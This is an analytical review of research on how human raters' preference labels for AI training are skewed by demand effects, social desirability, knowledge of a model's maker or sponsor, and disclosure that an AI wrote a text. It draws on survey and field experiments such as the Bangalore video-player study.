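The effect should be larger on raters in daily contact with the developer's researchers than on people who skim a consent form. It should be smaller on vendor contractors who never learn the client's name, unless they guess it.

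Most sponsors in these experiments weren't asking about their own products, whereas an AI developer usually is. This probably makes the effect stronger, as it seems to have done in interviews in Bangalore, where people favoured a device they believed their interviewer had made. But when both responses come from the same developer, choosing one over the other doesn't flatter the company, so a rater who wants to please it can only choose the response she thinks it would prefer its model to give.

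A rater may not know which answer the developer prefers. It is easy to guess what a coalition of gun owners wants to hear, but harder to guess how a developer wants a question about ibuprofen answered. If some raters think the company wants caution and others think it wants directness, their guesses will partly cancel out in the average, though they will still add noise. The overall effect should therefore be smaller than in the gun survey, except on subjects where the company has a well-known reputation.

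Many people already have opinions about gun control or political parties when they take a survey, but a rater may have no view of two unfamiliar paragraphs until she has to choose between them. She should therefore be easier to sway than a survey respondent when the choice is close. Detailed guidelines should reduce the effect because raters would have less to infer from the sponsor's name.

Raters also have more reason to care what the sponsor thinks than survey respondents do. The respondents had no ongoing work to lose, and nobody could mark an opinion on gun control as wrong. A rater may work for one sponsor for months, while reviewers check her labels and decide whether she gets more work. Leeper and Thorson found that experience with surveys made no difference, but an experienced survey-taker has answered questions for many sponsors and may not depend on any of them. Depending on one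 sponsor probably strengthens a rater's wish to please it.

Naming the sponsor may matter less for raters who have worked for the same client for a long time, because they can learn the client's tastes from reviewers' corrections alone. An experiment that revealed the name to half of these raters might then find almost no difference between the groups, even though both were labelling to please the client.

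## Do people give the answer they think is wanted, or the one that looks good?

A rater can learn what her client likes from a reviewer's corrections, even if nobody tells her the client's name. Psychologists and economists measure the effects of such knowledge, called demand effects, in experiments. They tell randomly chosen participants what result the researchers expect or would like, then compare their answers with those of participants who were told nothing. The effect of wanting to look good needs separate evidence, because that wish can sway a rater who doesn't know what the client wants.

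### From a cue to a changed answer

A rater comparing the two ibuprofen answers shows a demand effect only if she notices a cue, such as a long run of medical prompts, and concludes from it that the company wants caution. She must then want to oblige or defy the company, and be able to change her answer accordingly. Changing her answer is easy when she is choosing between A and B, but harder in many experiments.

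In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush describe participants by their knowledge, motivation and strategy. Participants may guess the researchers' hypothesis correctly, guess it wrongly or form no hypothesis, and those who form one may want to comply with it or work against it. A rater who wants to please the company but wrongly thinks it wants caution will push the labels away from what it really wants, while a hostile rater with the same mistaken belief may push them towards it.

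Participants can act on their motive in several ways. A rater might fake her preference, marking the cautious answer as better while privately preferring the blunt one. She might deliberately imagine herself as a worried patient until the cautious answer seems better to her. Or she might make herself prefer it without realising she has done so, which Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control. They cite an experiment in which people tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt. In later interviews, about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

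People who know a study's hypothesis may not admit it. Corneille and Lush describe a study in which Nichols and Maner told participants the hypothesis at the start. In interviews afterwards, no participant admitted to knowing it.

Economists have turned belief and motive into a formula. In the model of de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, a participant chooses the action a that gives the highest value of:

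U(a) = v(a) + φ · E[h] · a

Here v(a) is what the action is worth to the participant on its own merits, and φ is how much the participant cares about pleasing the researchers. E[h] is the participant's belief about what the researchers want, from −1 (certainly less of a) to +1 (certainly more). Someone who is 80% sure that the researchers want more has an E[h] of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. There is no demand effect if the participant can't tell whether the researchers want more or less (E[h] = 0) or doesn't care about pleasing them (φ = 0). A participant with a negative φ defies the researchers.

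The formula also implies that a cue can move a weak opinion further than a firm one. Suppose a rater scores the cautious answer out of 100, her honest score is a*, and her dislike of giving any other score grows with the square of its distance from a*, so that v(a) = −(c/2)(a − a*)². Her best choice is then a* + φE[h]/c. If φ is 2 and E[h] is 0.6, a rater with a firm opinion (c = 1) adds 1.2 points to her honest score, while a rater with hardly any opinion (c = 0.1) adds 12.

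### What happens when researchers say what they want

Researchers usually report demand effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. In one experiment from *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), people received a dollar and decided how much of it to give to a stranger, a task known as the dictator game. The standard deviation of their gifts was 25 cents, so an effect of 0.13 SD would be about 3 cents. Hedges' g is also measured in standard deviations. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples.

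The broadest evidence is *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles, Wyatt and Frank, 2025), which combined 252 results from 52 studies that gave people explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). If answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of people who receive such a cue would score above the average for people who don't, compared with 50% if the cue had no effect.

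The effects varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any single study. Coles and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.46 (a moderate shift against the hypothesis) to 0.89 (a large shift towards it). If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of them go against the hypothesis. Most participants were students who took part in person, and Woodley and colleagues note that the effects were smaller online.

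De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, who did one of eleven tasks such as sharing money, investing it or pressing keys for ten minutes. The researchers told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more than they normally would, and told others that they expected people to do less. The gap between these groups averaged 0.13 SD, and in most tasks it was not distinguishable from zero. Other participants read a request to do more or less than usual, which began "You will do us a favor if you". The gap between these groups averaged about 0.6 SD and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 across the tasks.

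All of these figures compare groups that the researchers pushed in opposite directions to put limits on the possible bias. If the two cues are equally effective, each group's answers differ from uninfluenced answers by about half the difference between the groups.

In the key-pressing task, de Quidt and colleagues also estimated that becoming certain the researchers wanted more effort increased people's effort as much as an extra 0.2 to 0.3 cents per 100 points would have. The main paid version of the task offered one cent per 100 points, so the wish to please was worth 20 to 30 percent of that rate.

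Pittsburgh economists later used almost the same request and found a much smaller effect. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested students from a university laboratory's participant pool and workers on Prolific and MTurk. One task asked students how much they would pay for a 90% chance of winning $10. The average across all groups was $6.33. Students who had read and heard that a higher choice would do the researchers a favour offered about $6.11, so the request evidently didn't raise their bids. The online groups also responded little to the request.

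Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, people read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Mummolo and Peterson gave randomly chosen participants hints about an experiment's purpose or told them its hypothesis. On average, this information did not change the effects of the experiments. They also offered some participants money to answer as the researchers expected. This occasionally made a difference, but they could not detect one when they pooled all the experiments.

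Woodley and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,252 experienced Prolific workers, and measured separately how cues about what the researchers expected affected people's beliefs and their behaviour. In the dictator game, 57% of those who read that the researchers expected larger gifts thought that was the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those who read nothing and 7% of those who read the opposite. The three groups gave an average of 35, 32 and 31 cents respectively. In the second experiment, people imagined being a vet who infects animals to develop cures, and decided whether to quit. Depending on the cue, between 32% and 85% thought the researchers expected people to quit, but only between 53% and 58% chose to. The third experiment used flashing images that supposedly changed how warmly people felt towards others with their politics. The cues did not produce a statistically significant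 change in behaviour, judgments or attitudes in any of the three experiments.

| Study | Participants | Cue | Change in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coles and colleagues | 52 studies, mostly of students in person | Various explicit cues | g = 0.21 on average, with wide variation |
| de Quidt and colleagues | About 19,000 people online | Stated expectation | Gap between opposite cues of about 0.13 SD |
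| de Quidt and colleagues | The same set of experiments | "You will do us a favor" | Gap between opposite cues of 0.23 to 1.06 SD |
| Winichakul and colleagues | Students, Prolific and MTurk workers | The same request in more general words | Small |
| Mummolo and Peterson | More than 12,000 people online | Hints or a stated hypothesis, sometimes with money | None detected on average |
| Woodley and colleagues | 2,252 Prolific workers | Stated expectation | None detected; pooled effects above 0.20 SD ruled out |

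### Why the results differ

Woodley and colleagues' results are closer to de Quidt and colleagues' than they look. Across the three experiments, the cue for "more" moved answers by about 0.07 SD, and the cue for "less" moved them by about 0.05 SD in the other direction. The gap between the two groups is therefore about 0.12 SD, almost the same as the 0.13 SD that de Quidt and colleagues found for a stated expectation. Neither the 0.07 nor the 0.05 estimate differs significantly from zero, so the true effect could be zero. But single experiments of this size can miss effects that would matter to a developer. In the vet experiment, 55% of people with no cue quit, and the results are compatible with the cue for quitting raising this share to as much as 66%.

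The two kinds of wording seem to have had such different effects in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments because one was a stronger cue. Stating an expectation tells people what the researchers think will happen, while asking for a favour also gives them a reason to care. Woodley and colleagues' participants learned the hypothesis and mostly ignored it, which suggests that they lacked a motive to act on it.

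The strength of the request can't explain why asking for a favour worked so much better for de Quidt and colleagues than for Winichakul and colleagues. Most of the tasks differed, and so did the wording. De Quidt and colleagues named the behaviour they wanted, such as giving more to the other participant, while Winichakul and colleagues asked for "a higher action", which people had to translate into each decision. Either difference might be responsible, and an effect measured in one task may not be as large in another.

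Winichakul and colleagues found small effects that mattered in one situation, when there was no real difference between two conditions. Pushing the conditions in opposite directions could then create an apparent difference in the larger online samples. Similarly, if raters are evenly split on the merits of two responses, even a weak cue can decide which one wins.

The setting probably matters too. Much of the early concern was about experimenters who revealed their expectations through their behavior. Corneille and Lush describe a study in which participants walked faster or slower after reading certain words, depending on which the experimenter expected. Mummolo and Peterson point out that an online survey removes such cues. People in their surveys also saw only one version of each experiment, so to help the researchers they had to work out how their answers should differ from those of people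 who saw the other version.

Raters see both responses at once and need only pick one, so even a rater who has no contact with the researchers can comply with what they seem to want more easily than Mummolo and Peterson's participants could. Mummolo and Peterson's main result also concerns the difference between two versions of an experiment. A cue that shifted answers to both versions by the same amount would leave that difference unchanged. But in preference labels, a uniform shift towards caution is the distortion that a developer would worry about.

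People who do the opposite of what they're asked can also make the average effect look smaller. De Quidt and colleagues had some participants do a task twice, and the second time asked them, as a favour, to do either more or less. About 65% changed in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% changed in the opposite direction. These participants were mostly obliging, or at least had no reason to object to the request.

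In an experiment on Prolific, reported in *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some of their 788 participants that the study aimed to confirm that players of violent video games were more aggressive than other people, an aim gamers had reason to object to. They told others that it aimed to confirm that players weren't more aggressive. Participants then competed at riddles against what they thought was another person, and chose how long a blast of unpleasant noise the loser would hear. When the stated aim was to clear gamers, people who played more violent games chose longer blasts, with a correlation of 0.18. When the stated aim was to show that gamers were aggressive, the correlation disappeared, and the change came from the heaviest players. A second experiment with 1,182 people, which measured aggression by questionnaire, produced a similar pattern.

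Psychologists call this kind of resistance reactance. It may be rare among raters comparing recipes but more common when a task seems insulting to a group they belong to. A rater who resents being treated as if they need protection could mark down every safety warning, including useful ones.

### Would a long-term rater be as hard to move?

The online results have persuaded some experts that demand effects are seldom a serious problem. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design can normally deal with them and that their potential impact is limited. But the review covers experiments, where the main question is often whether a treatment has an effect and in which direction. Developers also need to know how strong a preference is, because the reward model learns the size of the difference between responses as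 well as its direction.

The workers in these experiments had reason to please researchers. Mummolo and Peterson chose MTurk partly because its workers need good approval ratings to qualify for more tasks, and researchers can refuse to pay for work they reject. Woodley and colleagues admitted only people with approval ratings above 99%, who had presumably learned to keep researchers happy. If needing approval were enough to make people say what researchers want to hear, these workers should have done so.

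However, a survey-taker can usually earn approval by paying attention and finishing the survey. Few researchers would reject someone for giving away 31 cents instead of 35. A rater whose employer checks her labels against its own has a direct financial reason to guess the employer's answer. The closest parallel is Mummolo and Peterson's offer of money to participants for matching the researchers' expectations. The offer had a weak effect, which is some evidence against worrying about raters. But raters have an easier guess to make. They only have to remember that the client likes caution, whereas Mummolo and Peterson's participants knew the hypothesis but saw only one version of each experiment, so they had to work out which answer would support it.

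Woodley and colleagues suggest that their participants had little incentive to help because they were anonymous, the stakes were modest and they had no personal relationship with the researchers. Raters who talk to a developer's staff every day on Slack are in a different position. Many of the participants may also have had settled views about generosity, animal welfare and politics, and the researchers accept that people may be easier to influence in ambiguous tasks. Choosing between two competent paragraphs about ibuprofen is an ambiguous task for most people.

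Employees routinely adjust their behaviour to what they think the boss wants. De Quidt and colleagues note that when a researcher plays the part of an employer, the experiment perhaps ought to include this response. They also expect that people may care more or less about pleasing a firm than a researcher. A developer is a firm and often acts as an employer, so φ could be quite different for its raters than for people pressing keys in an economics experiment.

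There is hardly any direct evidence on people at work. McCambridge and colleagues found one study of 73 workers in an American furniture factory, published in 1970. Productivity rose briefly after the researchers told the workers about the study, but the researchers had also recently reassigned the foremen, and the report gives no statistical tests. Even if the rise was real, the workers were responding to the news that someone was studying them, which isn't the same as guessing what a particular client prefers.

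In a short, anonymous labelling task, telling raters what the developer hopes to find probably produces little or no demand effect. The experiments behind this expectation are a poor guide to a six-week contract with weekly corrections. Dependence on one client could make raters more compliant, or experience could make them more confident about disagreeing. Nobody seems to have tested which tendency is stronger.

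### When an answer looks good

Demand effects and social desirability bias often push raters towards the same answer. Choosing the cautious ibuprofen answer pleases a company that likes caution and also makes the rater look responsible. But if the company announces that its model has become too preachy, a rater who wants to please it should lean towards the blunt answer, while one who wants to look responsible should still choose the cautious one.

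The dictator game gives some evidence of what happens when the two conflict, because giving more looks generous and giving less looks mean. When de Quidt and colleagues stated an expectation of larger gifts, people gave about 0.26 SD more than people who received no cue. An expectation of smaller gifts had almost no effect. This would fit with people complying more readily when the requested answer also looks good. The result isn't firm, because Woodley and colleagues found a similar but much weaker pattern in their version. The stronger request for a favour also moved people in both directions. In the *Online Appendix* to an earlier version of their paper, de Quidt and colleagues report that, when the same people played twice, asking for more raised gifts by 0.51 SD and asking for less lowered them by 0.38 SD.

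Wanting to look good may make people less compliant. Corneille and Lush report that in Nichols and Maner's study, people who scored higher on a test of social desirability were less likely to behave as the stated hypothesis predicted. Perhaps they didn't want to seem easily led. The gamers who chose shorter noise blasts may also have cared more about not looking aggressive than about thwarting the researchers.

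Researchers usually measure social desirability bias by varying how private the answers are. Turner and colleagues (1998), in *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*, randomly assigned about 1,700 American boys and young men to answer sensitive questions on paper or on a computer that read the questions aloud through headphones. Sexual contact with another male was reported by 1.5% of those answering on paper and 5.5% of those using the computer. Neither group had to say anything to an interviewer, so the difference came from what looks like a fairly small gain in privacy.

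In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked recent university graduates about their academic records by telephone interview, automated telephone call or web survey. They compared the answers with the university's files, so they could check whether more disclosure meant more accurate answers. People disclosed more unflattering information on the web than to an interviewer, and their web answers were more accurate. The automated call fell in between.

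Most sensitive questions probably produce smaller shifts. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed three decades of list experiments. In a list experiment, one group says how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. The bias, measured by comparing these estimates with answers to direct questions, was typically below 10 percentage points and in some areas close to zero.

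These studies mostly ask people about themselves, but raters judge text. Preferring one paragraph to another reveals less about a person than admitting to drug use does, so the shift in labels should usually be smaller. But survey respondents are often anonymous, whereas a labelling platform normally links every choice to an account, and a reviewer may look at it.

Blair, Coppock and Moor argue that people misreport when they have someone in mind who could learn their answer, would prefer a different one and could penalize them for answering honestly. A reviewer can easily fit this description. Raters can also fit it themselves to some extent, because people like to think well of themselves. Hiding labels from reviewers might therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

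Judgments of offensiveness are probably among the labels most vulnerable to raters' wish to look good. A rater who laughs at an ethnic joke may still mark it as offensive, because calling it harmless could make her look prejudiced. If two erotic stories both follow the developer's rules, a rater may choose the tamer one to avoid seeming too interested in the other. On questions about drugs, self-harm or medical risk, raters may vote for answers with warnings more often than they otherwise would, since few people want to be on record as preferring the answer without one.

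Political labels are harder to predict because which answer looks respectable depends on who the rater thinks will see her choice. A rater might favour a balanced answer about immigration if she thinks the company wants to avoid controversy, and a more partisan one if she thinks her reviewer shares her views. By contrast, social desirability should hardly affect a choice between two pieces of code when only one runs.

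## Does knowing who made a product change how people rate it?

AI developers usually ask raters to judge the developers' own models. A field experiment in India tested a similar situation with mobile phones. For *Yours is Better!* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues interviewed 450 men in Bangalore for two or three minutes each.

### Two identical videos

The first experiment used 200 of the interviews. A researcher showed each man the same 21-second music clip on two identical phones. She told him that she was trying to improve video players and that one of the phones used "my new player". She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. Only 56 men correctly said they looked the same, while 103 preferred the video on the phone with her supposed player and 41 preferred the other. Dell and colleagues therefore report that people were about 2.5 times as likely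 to prefer the version they believed the interviewer had developed.

Half of the men drove auto rickshaws, and the other half were students at an elite scientific institute. One interviewer was a white foreigner and the other was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood. Most drivers spoke little English, so the local interviewer translated when the foreign interviewer spoke with them. Each interviewer conducted 50 interviews with each group.

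| Interviewer and participants | Preferred the interviewer's video | Preferred the other video | Saw no difference | Ratio of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, with translator; drivers | 70% | 14% | 16% | 5.0 |
| Local; drivers | 38% | 18% | 44% | 2.1 |
| Foreign; students | 50% | 22% | 28% | 2.3 |
| Local; students | 48% | 28% | 24% | 1.7 |
| All 200 | 51.5% | 20.5% | 28% | 2.5 |

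The ratios leave out everyone who saw no difference, so they can be misleading. The ratio of 5 compares 35 drivers with 7. When the local interviewer worked alone, 9 drivers chose the other phone, hardly more than 7. The main change was in the share who correctly said the videos looked the same, which was 44% with the local interviewer and 16% with the foreign one.

A developer that doesn't allow ties would force undecided raters to choose. If the 56 men who saw no difference had split evenly, 131 of the 200, or about 66%, would have picked the interviewer's phone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that share corresponds to a score difference of 0.64 between two identical videos.

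In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video plainly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 pixels and halving its frame rate. When the interviewers didn't associate themselves with either video, 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer presented it as hers, 27 of 50 drivers and 10 of 50 students preferred it. When the local interviewer presented it as hers, 18 of 50 drivers preferred it. Dell and colleagues did not test the local interviewer with students.

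The drivers' 27 to 19 preference for the poor video over the good one could be due to chance, but the increase from 4 to 27 in the number preferring the poor video is far too large for that. The students' results are just as relevant to preference labels. When nobody claimed either video, 47 of 50 students recognised the better one, so a strong enough cue can evidently affect some judgments that aren't close.

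### What the interviewer's presence adds

Dell and colleagues write that Indians usually attribute high social status to white foreigners, and that having a translator raised the foreign interviewer's status further. Drivers may have found it harder to tell her that her work made no difference. However, the evidence that she had a stronger effect than her colleague is weak. The difference between them could have been due to chance in the first experiment, and was barely statistically significant in the second (p = 0.049). The drivers who met her also faced two people instead of one, and Dell and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of her status from that of the translator.

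The bias can appear without a large status gap. Both interviewers were graduate students, much like the students they interviewed, and the researchers didn't pay these participants. The students still preferred the interviewer's phone by 49 to 25.

The ratios from Bangalore are a poor forecast for preference labels because most raters never meet anyone from the company whose model they judge. Even a daily chat with the developer's researchers probably puts less pressure on a rater than an interviewer standing beside the rickshaw. But a contractor may admire a famous AI company without meeting its staff, and the Bangalore interviews don't show how much of the effect would remain in that case.

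Many of the men gave detailed reasons for their choices. A student praised the "better frame rate" of one of two identical videos. Dell and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to believe the interviewer's version was superior, and weren't telling her what she wanted to hear. If they are right, asking raters to explain their labels would do little to reveal the bias, because a rater could give a sincere and convincing explanation of a difference that doesn't exist.

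The men may also have seen an improvement because they expected one. The interviewer said that she was working to make video players better and that her player was new. Even someone with no wish to please her could reasonably expect the newer player to look better, and then notice whatever seemed to confirm it.

### The same model with a different introduction

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of expectations using products they had not built. They recruited 162 US workers on Prolific and gave each person one of six models to work with: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4).

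Before they used the model, participants each saw a web page that gave a model's name and release year, listed scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with the rest of its family. For 54 people, the page accurately described the model they were about to use. For another 54 it described a more capable model from the same company, and for another 54 a less capable one, so someone who believed they were using GPT-5 might have been using GPT-3.5.

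Participants rated the model's intelligence from 1 to 7 before using it. The average was 5.46 among those who expected a better model than they got, 5.33 among those given an accurate description, and 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. The highest and lowest averages differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Most of that difference came from understating the model's abilities, and overstating them did not raise ratings significantly above those for an accurate description. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use, on a scale from 1 to 5, followed the same order with a smaller gap (4.21, 4.05 and 3.96).

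Morabito and colleagues write in one sentence that the first questionnaire came before the web page, in which case the page couldn't have caused these differences. Everywhere else they treat the ratings as a response to the page, so the order in that sentence is probably wrong.

Each person then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks with the model's help. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of letters. The best entry in each task earned a $10 bonus.

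After the tasks, people who had expected too much lowered their ratings and people who had expected too little raised them, with larger corrections for larger mismatches. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not fully close. This finding is less certain than the one from before use, because they give the changes in ratings but not the groups' averages after use or a statistical test of the remaining gap. The comparison was in one respect a hard test of their claim, because the people who had been promised too much were using weaker models on average. If experience had completely replaced expectation, their ratings should have ended up lower.

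The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of what people produced. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and people with more capable models got better grades whatever description they had read on the web page. GPT-5's grades agreed only modestly with those of three human graders, but the humans agreed with one another no better. The grading was noisy but good enough to detect differences between models.

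The quality of a person's work didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed either. Opinions improved when people felt the model had met their expectations and when they became more confident about doing the tasks with it. A developer that advertises a new version heavily could therefore raise expectations and get worse satisfaction ratings than one that says little about the same model.

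Expectations also affected how people worked. On the letters task, people who expected a strong model sent more but shorter messages, often just telling it to try again, while those who expected a weak model wrote longer messages and built more on its suggestions. When raters write the prompts as well as judge the responses, their beliefs about the model could change the responses they judge.

The result from Morabito and colleagues applies more directly to ratings that users give inside a product whose name they can see than to public leaderboards. Their participants rated one model at a time and never chose between two responses, and Arena hides the models' names until people have voted. The experiment therefore doesn't show, as the paper concludes, that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure the management of expectations at least as much as they measure the model.

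### Help from an AI that didn't exist

Earlier studies went further by removing the AI altogether. Researchers call them placebo studies, after the inactive pills in medical trials. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), people solved word puzzles whose difficulty an AI was supposedly adjusting to suit them, but nothing was adjusting it.

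The analysis of the first experiment included 255 people in three groups. One group was told that the system reacted to their mistakes, another that an AI read their stress from a webcam, and the third that they would get no help. People in the first group expected to do better than those without help, and afterwards still thought they had. The webcam story had no significant effect.

In the second experiment, 75 people tried the puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam AI. They expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with it and 21 without it, and afterwards they rated their performance higher with it. They solved 61% of the puzzles in both cases. The webcam story may have raised expectations and ratings in this experiment because each person could compare having the AI with having no help. The comparison also made the researchers' interest in the AI more obvious, so some people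 may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, provide some evidence against that explanation. They told half of 64 people in a laboratory that an AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. They told the other half it had helped. The task was to identify letters that flashed on a screen, and there was again no AI. Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. A repeat of the study with 95 people online also found that negative descriptions did not change expectations.

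The negative description did not lower people's expectations, as it should have if they had simply repeated what the researchers told them. They may have assumed that nobody would build an AI to make people worse at a task, or that the researchers secretly hoped it would work. Morabito and colleagues did lower expectations, perhaps because they used familiar model names and showed how each model compared with others. A rater who knows a developer's reputation may likewise pay little attention to a neutral description on the labelling screen.

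### When people learn that an AI wrote the answer

Raters might also react simply to knowing that a text comes from an AI. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed people popular questions, each with an answer from a person or an AI, and told a random half of them who or what had written it. People generally preferred the AI answers, but this preference shrank significantly when they knew the source. According to HSE University's summary of the research, *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, the questions ranged from politics to programming, and the AI answers came from several models, including ChatGPT and Claude.

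Parshakov and colleagues interpret the change as a bias against AI content. It could also include a bias in favour of people, because participants who learned that an AI wrote some answers also learned that humans wrote the others. Someone who admires the effort of a volunteer on a programming forum might rate the volunteer's answer higher without thinking less of the AI's.

Other studies suggest that the reaction depends on the question and the person. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), participants found texts by people and by ChatGPT about equally competent and trustworthy, even when the design of the page made it obvious that ChatGPT was the source. This doesn't directly contradict Parshakov and colleagues, because someone can find a text credible and still prefer one by a human. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI-written research summaries, cites an experiment by Li and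 colleagues in which disclosing the use of AI lowered quality ratings on average. Some readers became highly critical, while others didn't react. A minority of raters could therefore change their labels a great deal even when the average effect is near zero.

This reaction may matter little for ordinary preference labels, because raters usually know that an AI wrote both responses. It matters more when a developer includes answers written by people, for instance to test whether its model's answers are as good. Raters who can tell which answers people wrote may then judge the author as well as the answer.

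### Three causes that can look alike

A person who prefers the interviewer's phone may want to please her, or may expect a better product from someone with her skills. Similarly, someone who marks down a chatbot's answer may dislike AI in general or expect little from the company behind it. To tell these causes apart, an experiment must vary one while holding the others constant.

| Cause | What the experiment should change | What it should keep the same | Closest study |
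|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the asker | Whether the person asking has a stake in the product | The product and every claim about its quality | Dell and colleagues, but the interviewer also called her player new |
| Expecting more from a known maker | The maker's name | The product, and an asker with no stake in it | Morabito and colleagues, but they changed the model's standing within one company's range |
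| Disliking AI as a source | Whether people believe a person or an AI wrote the text | The text, with no company named | Parshakov and colleagues, but knowing the origin could also raise ratings of human answers |

The Bangalore study could have tested for politeness to the player's maker by having a second interviewer describe the player as a stranger's new invention. If people had favoured it just as much, politeness to its maker couldn't explain the result. The interviews without any claim of ownership don't settle this, because removing "my new player" from the script also removed the claim that the player was new.

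Morabito and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of participants' expectations, because flattering OpenAI or Anthropic would not have helped the university researchers who asked the questions. Participants could still have guessed that the researchers expected higher ratings for the more impressive description. But experiments on demand effects suggest that such guesses have little influence on anonymous online workers, so participants' own expectations are the more likely explanation.

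Researchers can separate dislike of AI from opinions about a company by asking people about their attitudes. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) reports an experiment on how people rated and ranked prevention messages by humans and an AI. A second study examined whether the influence of disclosure varied with people's general attitude towards AI. If only people with a negative attitude reacted to the disclosure, a general dislike of AI would explain the result better than any one company's reputation.

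Ratings collected with every name hidden give a baseline for measuring how much knowing the maker changes them. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), 117 people on Prolific gave 1,392 ratings to texts from four models. The researchers hid which model had written each text and randomised the order, so that brand reputation couldn't explain the differences in ratings. Measuring the effect of reputation would have required a second group that saw the names, which the study didn't have. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that AI models acting as judges can also change their votes when someone changes the names on the texts.

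### When a maker's reputation cancels out

A shift in ratings does not always become a shift in preference labels. Suppose that knowing the maker adds an amount b to a rater's opinion of anything the company produces. If the same company's model wrote both responses, b cancels out of the difference in scores:

(r_A + b) − (r_B + b) = r_A − r_B

If both responses benefit equally from the developer's name, as is usual when a developer collects labels for training, the rater's choice is the same as it would have been without the name. If only response A benefits, the difference between the two responses' ratings becomes r_A + b − r_B. Among the men in Bangalore who expressed a preference, 103 chose the interviewer's phone and 41 chose the other, which corresponds to a b of about 0.92. An advantage of that size would turn an even split into roughly 72 to 28.

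One response can gain such an advantage when a company compares its model with a competitor's and raters can see the names, or when the screen labels one response as coming from a newer version. Reputation can also affect scores for single responses, because there is no second response to cancel its effect. A company that compared last year's average user rating with this year's could mistake the effect of a successful advertising campaign for an improvement in its model.

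Even when the same model wrote both responses, the effect of the company's reputation may not cancel out completely, because a reputation can favour one kind of answer over another. A rater who knows that the two ibuprofen answers come from a company known for medical expertise may trust the blunt one more than she otherwise would, because she assumes the company has checked the facts. She would then be more likely to choose it, even though the company might have preferred a more cautious answer. A rater's expectations about a company can therefore push her choice in the opposite direction from her wish to please it.

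### The experiment nobody seems to have published

A direct test would tell randomly chosen raters that a particular AI developer was paying for their labels, give all raters the same pairs of responses, and compare the two groups' choices. No published experiment of this kind turned up in a limited search, though one may exist. A developer could also have run one without publishing the results.

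One of the studies closest to this question varied an AI's stated nationality rather than its maker. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people discussed a topic with a model presented as coming from their own country or another one. The foreign label lowered the kind of trust people place in another person, but not their trust in the model as a tool. Their opinions shifted by about the same amount under either label, which the researchers had not predicted. This is only indirect evidence about ratings, because being persuaded by a model is different from judging its answers, and a country's name may not affect people as a company's would.

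The missing experiment would be hard to interpret because naming the sponsor also suggests who made the responses. Most raters who learn that OpenAI is paying will assume that they are judging OpenAI's models. If their labels changed, the cause could be either the sponsor or the presumed developer. Researchers could separate these effects by telling all raters that the responses came from several companies' models and varying only who was paying. Another set of raters could work for a university and be told which company's model wrote the responses.

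The distinction between knowing the sponsor and knowing the maker would matter to a developer deciding what to hide from raters. If the sponsor's name alone changed the labels, hiring a neutral body to collect them might help. It would not help if the change came from knowing the maker and raters could still see or guess whose model they were judging.

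## Do people choose differently when they know their answers train an AI?

Raters usually know that their choices help train an AI, even when they don't know who the sponsor is or whose model they are judging. This knowledge could change their labels even if they don't want to please anyone, because they may care how the AI will treat other people. The main evidence that people act on such knowledge comes from a bargaining game.

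### Turning down money to teach a machine

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player accepts, both receive the proposed amounts; otherwise, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30%. Researchers therefore use the game to measure how much money people will give up rather than accept unfair treatment.

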